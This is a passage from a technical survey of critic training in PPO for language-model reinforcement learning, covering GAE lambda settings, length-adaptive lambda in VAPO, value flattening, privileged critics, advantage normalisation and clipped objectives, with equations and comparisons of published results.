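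But the critic may be wrong. Suppose the token begins an unusual but sound argument, and the true chance of success after it is 0.8. The true advantage is then 0.2, and the estimate with $\lambda=1$ still equals it on average. With $\lambda=0$, the estimate stays at −0.3 however many responses the policy samples. With $\lambda=0.5$, half of the critic's error of 0.5 enters the estimate, making it −0.025 instead of the 0.225 that a correct prediction would give. In general, an error in the prediction $k$ tokens later has a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ in the estimate.

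Setting $\lambda$ below 1 therefore adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues contrast this with discounting, which biases the gradient even when the critic is perfect.

### Reward decay

Schulman's team developed GAE for simulated robots learning to run and stand up. Yuan and colleagues trace the usual setting of $\lambda=0.95$ to such tasks, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode and make the return noisy. Practitioners kept the setting for training on human feedback, and NVIDIA still gives it as the default.

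A language model's reward usually comes at the end of the response, and the reward's weight in the advantage of a token $n$ steps earlier is $\lambda^n$. At $\lambda=0.95$, the weight is 0.006 for a token 100 steps earlier and about $5\times10^{-23}$ for one 1,000 steps earlier. An early token's advantage then depends almost entirely on how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens.

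With an accurate critic this would do no harm, because a good step would raise the very next prediction. But in standard PPO the critic learns with the same $\lambda$. Its target at each position is

$$V_t^{\text{target}}=\hat A_t+V(s_t)$$

In the four-token example, the targets at $\lambda=1$ all equal the observed reward of 1. At $\lambda=0.5$ they are 0.5875, 0.575, 0.85 and 1. The prediction before the second token was 0.6, so training toward the target of 0.575 would slightly lower it, even though the response succeeded.

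In a long response, the critic's predictions at early positions are trained almost entirely on its predictions slightly later on, which at first contain little information about the reward. If a critic stored a separate number for each position, one round of updates at $\lambda=0.95$ would carry the reward back about 20 tokens on average, and an 8,000-token response would need about 400 rounds. A neural network generalises across positions and can learn faster, but its errors also spread between positions. The targets also change whenever the predictions do, and Yuan's team notes that this tends to make training unstable.

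### Separate values of λ for the policy and the critic

VC-PPO, the method that introduced value pretraining, addresses reward decay by using a different $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic learns with $\lambda=1$, so its target is the observed reward at every position. The policy uses a smaller $\lambda$, usually 0.95. The algorithm needs only one set of value predictions per batch and applies the GAE formula to it twice, once with each $\lambda$.

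Keeping the policy's $\lambda$ below 1 reduces noise in the advantage estimates. If the residuals are uncorrelated and equally variable, the variance of the advantage is proportional to the sum of $\lambda^{2l}$ over the remaining tokens. With 1,000 tokens left, this sum is 1,000 at $\lambda=1$ and about 10 at $\lambda=0.95$, so the smaller value reduces the standard deviation to about a tenth. This reduction matters less for the critic. Yuan and colleagues conclude from their experiments that noise harms regression less than it harms policy-gradient training.

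They also argue that a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation shows only that the baseline term $-V(s_t)$ drops out. The later predictions remain in the sum, and their errors bias the gradient when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1. The benefit of a separate $\lambda$ for the critic is that it learns from the actual reward, which should make those errors smaller.

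To find the best value for the policy, the team varied its $\lambda$ and kept the critic's at 1, again with about 8,000 tokens of context:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

GRPO scored 35.8% in the same setting, so the critic beat a group baseline only with a suitable, nonzero amount of bootstrapping. With 16,000 tokens of context, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The two methods scored about the same on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on Codeforces programming problems. Most of the training data was mathematical.

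The version without separate $\lambda$ values probably used $\lambda=1$ for both networks, so these runs do not show what happens when a pretrained critic also learns with $\lambda=0.95$.

### Length-adaptive λ

A fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long responses very differently. At $\lambda=0.95$, the reward has a weight of 0.36 for a token 20 steps from the end and practically none for a token thousands of steps away. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a method from the same group at ByteDance, therefore set the policy's $\lambda$ separately for each response. The weights $1,\lambda,\lambda^2,\dots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which measures how many residuals effectively count. VAPO makes this number a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response length $L$:

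$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha L\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the value used in these experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.9975 for an 8,000-token response. The advantage of an early token in the longer response then draws on about 400 residuals, compared with 20 at $\lambda=0.95$.

The reward's weight at the first token is now nearly the same for all long responses:

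$$\lambda^{L}=\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}\Big)^{L}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0.05$, this weight is still only about $2\times10^{-9}$, and the reward has a weight above 1% only in roughly the last quarter of the response. The reward's direct effect on the opening tokens therefore can't explain VAPO's gain. The gain more likely comes from the advantage now depending on predictions made much later in the response, when the critic has more of the solution as input. Larger values of $\alpha$ give the reward more weight. Wei and colleagues, who use the same formula, give minimum weights of 0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$.

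Yue and colleagues argue that a fixed $\lambda$ can be unsuitable even with a perfect critic, because it makes advantage estimates too noisy for short responses and too biased for long ones. However, the bias arises only when the critic is imperfect, since exact value predictions add no bias at any $\lambda$.

### VAPO's results

VAPO combines length-adaptive $\lambda$ with six other changes to PPO, including value pretraining and a critic trained with $\lambda=1$. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B without supervised fine-tuning, it scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO and 5% for ordinary PPO. The team then removed each change in turn:

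| Change removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Value pretraining | 11% |
| Separate $\lambda$ for policy and critic | 33% |
| Length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Looser limit on raising a token's probability | 46% |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 53% |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| Sixteen responses per prompt | 55% |

The VAPO paper attributes the 27-point loss without separate $\lambda$ values to reward decay, which kept the policy from learning to use long responses fully. Removing length-adaptive $\lambda$ lowered the score by 15 points. The losses from removing each of the seven changes add up to 123 points, more than twice the gap between VAPO and ordinary PPO. The changes must therefore depend on one another, so the losses don't measure independent contributions.

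VAPO needed 60% as many updates as DAPO to reach DAPO's final score, and it reached its own best score within 5,000 updates. Three repeat runs peaked at 60% to 61%, and none crashed. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since both methods come from ByteDance and start from the same model, and VAPO borrows two of DAPO's changes. But VAPO also imitates its own correct responses, which DAPO does not. Without this step, VAPO scored 54%, which cut its lead over DAPO from 10 points to 4. Its saving in computation is also smaller than its saving in updates, because each update involves training and running a critic.

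### The case for λ = 1

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) from StepFun and Tsinghua University found that a much simpler recipe was enough. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B without supervised fine-tuning, but used ordinary PPO with $\lambda=1$ for both the policy and the critic, and no KL penalty. The advantage is then $R-V(s_t)$, and the critic's target is $R$ at every position.

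Hu's team argues that large batches average away noise, so there is no need to accept bias to reduce it. Each step used 128 prompts with 64 responses each, or 8,192 responses in all. Setting $\lambda=1$ also makes an untrained critic less dangerous, since its errors can add noise but not bias. They started the critic from the base model with a random head and updated it 12 times for each policy update.

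In a 200-step test, the reward rose quickly and then steadily with $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=0.95$, it rose much more slowly and response lengths fell sharply. The responses in this test were only about 300 to 1,200 tokens long.

The final model reached roughly DAPO's level on AIME and slightly surpassed DeepSeek's model trained by reinforcement learning from the same base, in a tenth of the steps:

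| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1% | 36.0% | 92.2% | 55.5% |
| DAPO, as tested by Hu's team | 48.3% | 37.9% | 71.8% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek's model | 47.0% | – | 91.6% | 55.0% |

DAPO's low scores on the last two benchmarks may be due more to its training data than to its algorithm. All the answers in that data were integers, and Hu and colleagues saw the model answer even multiple-choice questions with integers.

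They also report that VAPO reached only about 60% of Open-Reasoner-Zero's score after the same number of iterations, but the two iteration counts may use different units. VAPO's curves are plotted against gradient updates. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 1,200 steps used nearly 10 million responses. If VAPO's batch size of 512 refers to responses, its 5,000 updates used about 2.6 million, which would make it the more efficient method per response.

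Hu's team credits the critic with keeping PPO training stable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO began to repeat itself and collapsed after about 240 steps, while PPO remained stable. The critic predicted low rewards for repetitive text, and PPO gave repeated tokens lower advantages than GRPO would have. But low predictions alone can't explain the lower advantages, because a lower prediction raises $R-V(s_t)$. The difference may come partly from groups in which every response fails. GRPO gives every token in these groups an advantage of zero, while $R-V(s_t)$ is negative wherever the critic still predicts some chance of success.

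### Values just below 1

Hu's team compared $\lambda=1$ only with 0.95. *Le Critique* tests a value much closer to 1, $\lambda=0.4^{1/8192}\approx0.999888$, chosen so that the reward keeps 40% of its weight over 8,192 tokens, the limit for a prompt and response together. Responses were limited to 6,144 tokens, so the weight never fell below about 50%.

The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on a mixture of procedurally generated reasoning puzzles. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the policy's reward, both with an ordinary critic and with one that was also given the correct answer. The experiment used two runs per setting on one family of tasks and measured training reward, not accuracy on a separate benchmark.

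Such a small change matters because the reward's weight depends on a power of $\lambda$ that grows with the length of the response:

| $\lambda$ | Reward's weight 1,000 tokens earlier | Reward's weight 8,192 tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $5\times10^{-23}$ | $3\times10^{-183}$ |
| 0.99 | $4\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-36}$ |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.999888 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

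On long responses, comparing $\lambda$ values of 0.95, 0.99 and 1 therefore tests only almost complete reliance on the critic and no reliance on it, with no intermediate levels. *Le Critique* lists several earlier studies with this gap, including those by Yuan's and Hu's teams, and notes that DeepSeek also reported only a comparison of 0.95 with 1. These results are good evidence that heavy bootstrapping can fail, but they don't establish that $\lambda=1$ is the best setting.

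The results also conflict. Hu's team got far worse results with the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.95 than at 1, while Yuan's team scored 12 points higher at 0.95. Differences in how the critics were trained probably explain much of this. Yuan's team pretrained the critic and always trained it to predict the observed reward. Hu's team did not pretrain the critic, and its target apparently used the same $\lambda$ as the policy, so at 0.95 it learned mostly from its own predictions. The lower setting may have failed there because it harmed the critic's training, not because bootstrapping is bad for the policy.

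A more informative search would keep the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and vary the weight $w$ that the reward has at the first token, setting the policy's $\lambda$ to $w^{1/L}$. *Le Critique* used $w=0.4$, equivalent to $\alpha\approx1.1$ in VAPO's formula, while VAPO's setting makes $w$ about $2\times10^{-9}$. Each improved on the setting it was compared with, but neither project tested the other's value. The best $w$ probably depends on the critic's accuracy and the batch size, so it may change during a run as the critic improves.

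## Where critics go wrong and what improves them

Bootstrapping helps only if the critic's predictions rise and fall with the policy's real chance of success. Training rewards can't show this directly, because each response gets only one reward. To test the critic directly, researchers can cut a response off partway, have the policy finish it many times from that point, and average the rewards. The critic's prediction should match this average, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of the true value.

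The estimate is itself noisy. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the true value is 0.5, its standard error is 0.11 with 20 continuations and 0.03 with 256, so precise tests need many continuations. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 64 responses at 19 intermediate points each, with 128 to 256 continuations per point, for a total of at least 155,000.

### What the tests found

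Kazemnejad and colleagues ran this test on PPO's critics using two sets of math problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K, with 256 continuations at each reasoning step. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the sampled value. For a 7-billion-parameter policy on MATH, the critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that almost always failed, and low values to ones that almost always succeeded.

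The critic did even worse at comparing alternatives. When Kazemnejad's team sampled five next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response. The team suspects that the critic memorised the early steps, which resemble its training data, and could not generalise to the more varied text that follows.

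Explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, so the critic's failure did not show up in it. This is likely because problems differ widely in difficulty, so a critic can explain most of the variance by recognising which problems are hard, even if it cannot tell a good step from a bad one within the same solution.

A test by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, supports this reading. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic on its responses, and compared the critic's predictions with sampled values at about 5,000 points in 1,000 mathematics problems. On problems new to the critic, its average error was 0.161. The error was 0.164 when the prediction at every point was the average reward of 40 responses to the same prompt. The critic's predictions were nearly identical to this group average, so it had learned each problem's difficulty and little else. Each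 sampled value came from only 20 continuations, so even an exact critic would have shown an error of up to about 0.09.

*Bringing Value Models Back* reports that even GPT-5 gave poor value estimates when simply prompted for them, although such models are good at judging finished responses. A value depends on how a particular policy would continue the response, which even a strong model can't predict without training.

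### Replacing the critic with sampled continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues turned their test into a training method, VinePPO. It divides each response into reasoning steps and samples nine continuations from the start of each step. The average reward of these continuations replaces the critic's prediction. A step's advantage is the average at its end minus the average at its start, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The rest of PPO stays the same. The estimate is correct on average with any number of continuations, and more continuations make it less noisy. With a 1.1-billion-parameter policy, accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from one to three to nine.

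VinePPO beat PPO and two group-baseline methods, GRPO and RLOO, on both datasets and with both sizes of policy. Each update took longer, but training needed far fewer of them:

| On MATH | 1.1B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Time per update, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Updates needed to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time needed to reach it | 3.0 times less | 1.51 times less |

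VinePPO also needs no memory for a critic and its optimiser, which saves about 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. When the sampling temperature was raised to 1.0, making sampling more random, VinePPO improved faster than at lower temperatures, while PPO's training diverged.

These results show the value of better credit assignment, but they don't establish that the critic's errors caused PPO's lower scores. The PPO runs used $\lambda=1$, so each advantage depended on the outcome of a single response. VinePPO averages nine outcomes after every step, so its advantages would be less noisy than PPO's even if PPO had a perfect critic. Comparing total time is fairer because it counts VinePPO's extra sampling.

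Sampling continuations from each step takes much more compute when responses are long. If steps keep the same length, doubling the length of a response doubles both the number of starting points and the average length of a continuation, so the number of sampled tokens quadruples. Responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. An 8,000-token response would require sampling about 60 times as many extra tokens as a 1,024-token one.

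Chen's team developed Numca, which reuses the responses already in the group instead of sampling new ones. It treats two partial solutions as the same state if the same numbers have appeared in both, and averages the final rewards of all responses that pass through that state. This reduced the error on mathematics problems from 0.164 to 0.136. On science questions, where numbers are less useful as milestones, the error was 0.217, no better than the group average's 0.215.

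### Value flattening

Li and colleagues studied the failure within responses in more detail and named it value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with PPO on the DAPO mathematics problems. Sampled values often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring test points, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. This happened throughout training, in both correct and incorrect responses. As training continued, the critic became better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

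The same thing happened in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The team could compare the critic's predictions with the known value of every square. With the training settings unchanged, the predictions were smoother and less accurate on larger grids.

Li's team traces the flattening partly to the critic's loss. With $\lambda=1$, every position in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. Write $v_t$ for the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ for the average prediction over the response. Each error splits into two parts, $v_t-R=(v_t-\bar v)+(\bar v-R)$. When these are squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because the deviations from the average add up to zero:

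$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The term $(\bar v-R)^2$ is the squared error of the average prediction. The remaining term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any rise or fall between positions adds to the loss. For example, predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 in a response with a reward of 1 have an average of 0.525. The loss is 0.2475, of which 0.2256 comes from the error of the average and 0.0219 from the variance. Predicting 0.525 at every position would remove the variance term.

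Over many responses, the true values still minimise squared error, however much they vary within a response. Accurate predictions tend to rise in responses that succeed and fall in those that fail. This brings their average closer to the reward, which reduces the loss by more than the variance adds. The penalty can therefore matter only while the critic is still learning from limited data.

The other cause Li's team proposes is redundancy. Neighbouring positions share all but one token of their text, so their hidden states are similar. The gradient for the critic's head is proportional to the prediction error times the hidden state, so neighbouring positions with similar errors give nearly the same gradient. Over a response of several thousand tokens, these gradients add up and push whole stretches of predictions in the same direction. Measurements confirmed that gradients from nearby tokens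 were closely aligned and that they became less similar as the distance between tokens grew.

### Training the critic on a few positions

The remedy is to apply the critic's loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's objective doesn't change. Compared with sampled values, this reduced the squared error in how predictions varied within a response by 36% at the first position, 11% at the second and 21% at the third.

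The resulting policies also scored higher:

| Policy and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse critic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, seven mathematics benchmarks | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 4B, six general reasoning benchmarks | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 8B, seven mathematics benchmarks | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| 8B, six general reasoning benchmarks | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

The gain over PPO in mathematics was 8 points for the smaller policy but only 2 for the larger one, so it may shrink further as policies grow. Training on three, four or eight positions worked about equally well, while training on 16 or 64 did little better than training on every token.

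The choice of positions mattered more than either explanation predicts. Using three random positions gave a score of 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, while using fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% gave 44.7%. Random positions apply the variance penalty to just as few predictions, and they are usually far apart in a response of thousands of tokens, so they should avoid most of the redundancy too. Covering the end of the response seems to explain part of the difference. Without the extra position at 95%, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 44.1%, and 18.3% of its output was repetitive, compared with 1.1% when that position was included. The remedy takes little compute and is worth trying, but why it works is still unclear.

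### Keeping predictions within the reward range

Qi and colleagues looked for faults in the rest of the critic's recipe by changing one component at a time. They developed their method, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), from the small test on 1,460 problems that the policy could already solve. A sound recipe should reach a reward of nearly 1 on such problems, so a lower reward points to a fault in the optimisation.

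With ordinary PPO at $\lambda=1$, the reward rose and then collapsed. Replacing PPO's limit on policy updates with a different rule, DPPO, made training stable, but lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again. At $\lambda=0.99$, the critic's errors enter the advantages through bootstrapping, so this setting served as a stress test for improvements to the critic.

The first of these improvements was to limit the critic's output. A linear head can output any number, and in the test it made predictions well outside the range from 0 to 1, although every reward was 0 or 1. BPCO passes the head's output $z$ through a function that keeps the prediction between the lowest and highest possible rewards:

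$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z\Big)$$

With rewards from 0 to 1, an output of 0 becomes a prediction of 0.5, and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. This change alone let the training reward approach 1 at $\lambda=0.99$. Training the critic on observed rewards instead of bootstrapped targets then made learning faster and steadier. *Le Critique* instead keeps predictions between 0 and 1 by training the critic to classify responses as successes or failures. It reports a small improvement over squared error in early experiments.

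### Advantage normalisation

Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch before updating the policy. They subtract the batch average $\bar A$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_A$:

$$\tilde A_t=\frac{\hat A_t-\bar A}{\sigma_A}$$

Qi's team argues that normalising advantages does harm once the policy is nearly perfect. Suppose a policy solves every problem 50% of the time and the critic predicts 0.5 throughout. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalisation doubles them. If the success rate later rises to 99% and the critic predicts 0.99, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 and normalisation multiplies the advantages by ten. The updates should shrink as the policy makes fewer mistakes, but normalisation keeps them large and amplifies any noise. Subtracting the average can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative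 one, which discourages a token that did better than expected.

In the small test, removing normalisation left the training reward about the same but improved accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not part of the training data. With a much larger training set, the gain was modest, probably because the policy was still far from solving every problem.

Other studies have found little effect or the opposite one, mostly with group baselines. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, compared normalising within each small batch, within each group, and not at all, and found no significant difference in accuracy or response length. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards should speed up learning when prompts differ widely. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language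 Model Generations* (2025), this normalisation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together, as a reward model's scores can be. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

The optimiser also complicates Qi's explanation. Wei and colleagues note that common optimisers such as AdamW make the size of an update largely independent of the size of the gradient. Slowly shrinking advantages would therefore not shrink the updates much. Leaving out normalisation may instead help because it preserves the signs of the advantages and their relative sizes across batches. It looks like a reasonable default for critic-based training, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for bounding the predictions.

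### BPCO against a group baseline

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Both methods used the same policy update rule and the same number of responses per iteration, but Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses to each prompt and BPCO sampled one. They also tested a critic-based method that differed from BPCO only in its unbounded predictions and normalised advantages. Both critic-based methods used length-adaptive $\lambda$.

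BPCO beat both alternatives in training reward and on AIME 2025 when training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on about 40,300 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. The team also trained two 30-billion-parameter models with about 3 billion parameters active per token. BPCO did better than Dr. GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B and about equally well on its base version. The older critic recipe stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps with Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a critic was worth using on that model only with the two changes.

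In a further experiment, a 4-billion-parameter policy learned from a rubric judge. BPCO improved faster than Dr. GRPO, which eventually caught up.

The comparison equalizes the number of responses but leaves out the computation and memory BPCO needs to run and train its critic. Using one response per prompt also lets BPCO train on sixteen times as many different prompts in each iteration. Some of its advantage may come from this variety, though the variety is itself a benefit of not needing groups.

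### Giving the critic hidden information

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Bahdanau's team did this in 2016 by giving their critic the reference translation. A privileged critic like this predicts $V_\phi(s_t,z)$, where $z$ is the information hidden from the policy. This might be the correct answer, a worked solution, a grading rubric, or the other responses to the same prompt with their rewards.

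The hidden information leaves the policy gradient unbiased if it is independent of the next token, given the text so far. The proof extends the one for ordinary baselines. Under this condition the average over $z$ separates from the average over tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_\phi(s,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big|\,s\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_\phi(s,z)\,\big|\,s\big]\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0$$

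A reference answer meets the condition because it was fixed before the policy wrote anything. The other responses in a group also meet it because the policy sampled them separately. The rest of the same response, its reward, and the output of a test run on it all fail the condition because they depend on the token. In the extreme case, a critic that received the response's own reward could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

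The proof covers the critic only as a baseline. With $\lambda$ below 1, an inexact privileged critic still adds the usual bootstrapping bias.

Some early methods for robots and games gave the critic the true state of the environment instead of the agent's history of observations. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) recounts how later work proved that the resulting gradients were biased and corrected them by giving the critic both the state and the history. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee of unbiased gradients from the full state to any signal that depends on it. A language-model critic normally receives the hidden information in addition to the full text.

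A reference answer makes it easier for a critic to compute the value, though it doesn't change what an ideal critic would predict, since the prompt already determines the answer. In Sudoku, for example, a critic without the reference answer has to determine whether a partly filled grid can still lead to a solution, which is nearly as hard as solving the puzzle. With the finished grid as an input, it only has to compare the two grids.

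### Results with privileged critics

*Le Critique*, from Mistral AI, compares a privileged critic, an ordinary critic and a group average in four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The tasks include Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles; CodeIO, in which the policy predicts the inputs or outputs of programs; and Sudoku, in which it fills in one cell per turn.

| Task | Hidden information | Responses per prompt | Eight-GPU machines with group average | Eight-GPU machines with critic |
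|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Correct answer | 1 | – | 4 |
| Reasoning Gym | Correct answer | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| CodeIO | The other three responses and their rewards | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Sudoku | Completed grid | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The privileged critic led to the highest reward in all four settings. Its improvement over an ordinary critic was smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses per prompt and largest on Sudoku, and the improvement in explained variance followed the same pattern. The ordinary critic did worse than the group average on Sudoku and slightly worse on CodeIO, so on those tasks a critic beat the group average only when it had the hidden information. All the main runs used $\lambda=1$, so the gains came entirely from less noisy gradients.

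The two kinds of critic used the same hardware, so comparing them is fair. Comparing them with the group average is less fair, because the critic needed two extra machines each time. The results are training rewards from two or three runs per setting, not scores on separate benchmarks.

That limitation matters because Qi and colleagues found that training reward can mislead. On their 1,460 problems, giving the critic the correct answers made the policy's reward rise faster and increased explained variance. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined. The policy never received the answers, so it could not have copied them, and it probably just fitted the small training set sooner and then began to overfit. On the 40,300 problems, giving the critic the answers improved both training and AIME accuracy. Official solutions helped modestly, although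 only about 7,300 problems had one.

A better critic did not always help, even without overfitting. In the rubric experiment, showing the critic the rubric increased explained variance but did not improve the policy. Qi's team suggests that the task may have been too easy for the rubric to matter.

*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang et al., 2026) uses the policy's own responses as the hidden information. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. To judge one of them, the critic also receives one correct and one incorrect response from the other seven, each labelled. If those seven are all correct or all incorrect, it receives two of them, plus the correct answer if all are incorrect.

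| Method | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| DAPO | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| PPO, critic given only the correct answer | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| PPO, critic given labelled responses | 50.3% | 51.6% |

The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Removing the labels, or always showing two responses with the same outcome, eliminated most of the gain. The extra information also partly made up for a smaller critic. With a 0.6-billion-parameter critic, the 4-billion-parameter policy still scored 47.8%. However, the method needs a group of responses for every prompt, so the critic can no longer learn from single responses.

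Liang's team checked both critics against 256 sampled continuations from each point. Near the end of a response, the squared error was about 0.05 for the critic that sees labelled responses and 0.15 for the ordinary critic. The critic with labelled responses gave a successful response a higher value than a failed one 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary critic. Some of this advantage may come from answer checking, since a nearly finished response often contains its final answer, which the critic can compare with the answer in a response labelled correct. The critic with labelled responses still had difficulty following progress from step to step. For the two kinds of reasoning that made up about 90% of the steps, the correlation between its predicted changes in value and the sampled changes was about 0.2, compared with about zero for the ordinary critic.

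## Updating the policy and running a full training step

The critic's advantages take effect only when the algorithm uses them to change the policy. In PPO this happens near the end of a cycle that involves every model introduced so far:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Have the policy write one or more responses to each prompt. A separate program built for fast generation usually does this with its own copy of the policy's weights, and records the probability of each token it samples.
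3. Score every finished response with the reward model, verifier or rubric judge.
4. Run the responses through the policy and the reference model to get each token's log-probability under both. The policy's figures are the "old" log-probabilities, which stay fixed for the rest of the step. The reference model's figures give the KL penalty, and runs without a penalty skip them.
5. Run the critic over the responses and store its prediction at every token.
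6. Combine the rewards and predictions into advantages and critic targets with GAE.
7. Split the batch into minibatches. On each one, update the critic towards its targets and the policy with the clipped objective described below. Many recipes go through the whole batch several times.
8. Send the new weights to the generation program and start again.

In NVIDIA's example settings, each step samples 32 prompts, generates 16 responses to each, and trains four times on those 512 responses. Each step updates the critic before the policy, but the advantages are already fixed by then, so improvements to the critic only help the policy from the next step on.

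### The clipped objective

After the first minibatch, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the data. A token that the current policy would write twice as often counts twice as much. The objective limits how much the policy can gain from changing this ratio:

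$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The usual $\epsilon$ is 0.2. While $\rho_t=1$, the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

If a token has an advantage of 0.5, its term in the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as its ratio rises from 1 to 1.2. Above 1.2, the term stays at 0.6, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −0.5, the term rises from −0.5 to −0.4 as the ratio falls from 1 to 0.8, and stays at −0.4 if the ratio falls further.

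The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when a ratio has moved the wrong way. All tokens share the same weights, so updates on other tokens might push the good token's ratio down to 0.7. Its term is then 0.35, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Likewise, a bad token whose ratio has risen to 1.5 keeps its full gradient. That gradient grows with the ratio, so NVIDIA's settings add a limit at a ratio of 10.

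Clipping switches off a token's gradient only after the ratio has crossed the limit, and it doesn't pull the ratio back. The guide to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* therefore recommends watching the average ratio, which should stay close to 1. An average of 2 or 0.1 means the updates are too large.

### Value clipping

Some recipes limit the critic in a similar way. If $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction stored in step 5 and $R$ the target, the loss becomes

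$$\tfrac12\max\Big((V_\phi-R)^2,\ (V_{\text{clip}}-R)^2\Big),\qquad V_{\text{clip}}=V_{\text{old}}+\text{clip}(V_\phi-V_{\text{old}},-\epsilon_V,\epsilon_V)$$

Suppose the stored prediction is 0.5, the target is 1 and $\epsilon_V$ is 0.2. Once the new prediction reaches 0.7, the loss stops falling and the gradient becomes zero. If the new prediction has dropped to 0.2, the unclipped error is larger than the clipped one, so the gradient remains. Clipping helps prevent sudden jumps in the critic's predictions, but it also slows learning when they are far from the target. It is off by default in NVIDIA's software, but the example settings turn it on with a limit of 0.2.

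### How ratio clipping treats rare and common tokens

PPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the change in probability it allows before clipping depends on the starting probability. At $\epsilon=0.2$, PPO clips a token that rises from 0.001 to 0.0013 but not one that rises from 0.80 to 0.95, although the second change is 500 times as large. A token that starts above 0.83 can never reach the upper limit of 1.2, because its probability can't exceed 1.

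Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to what the ratio stands in for. The theory behind PPO limits the total variation between the two policies, which is half the sum of the changes in probability over all possible next tokens:

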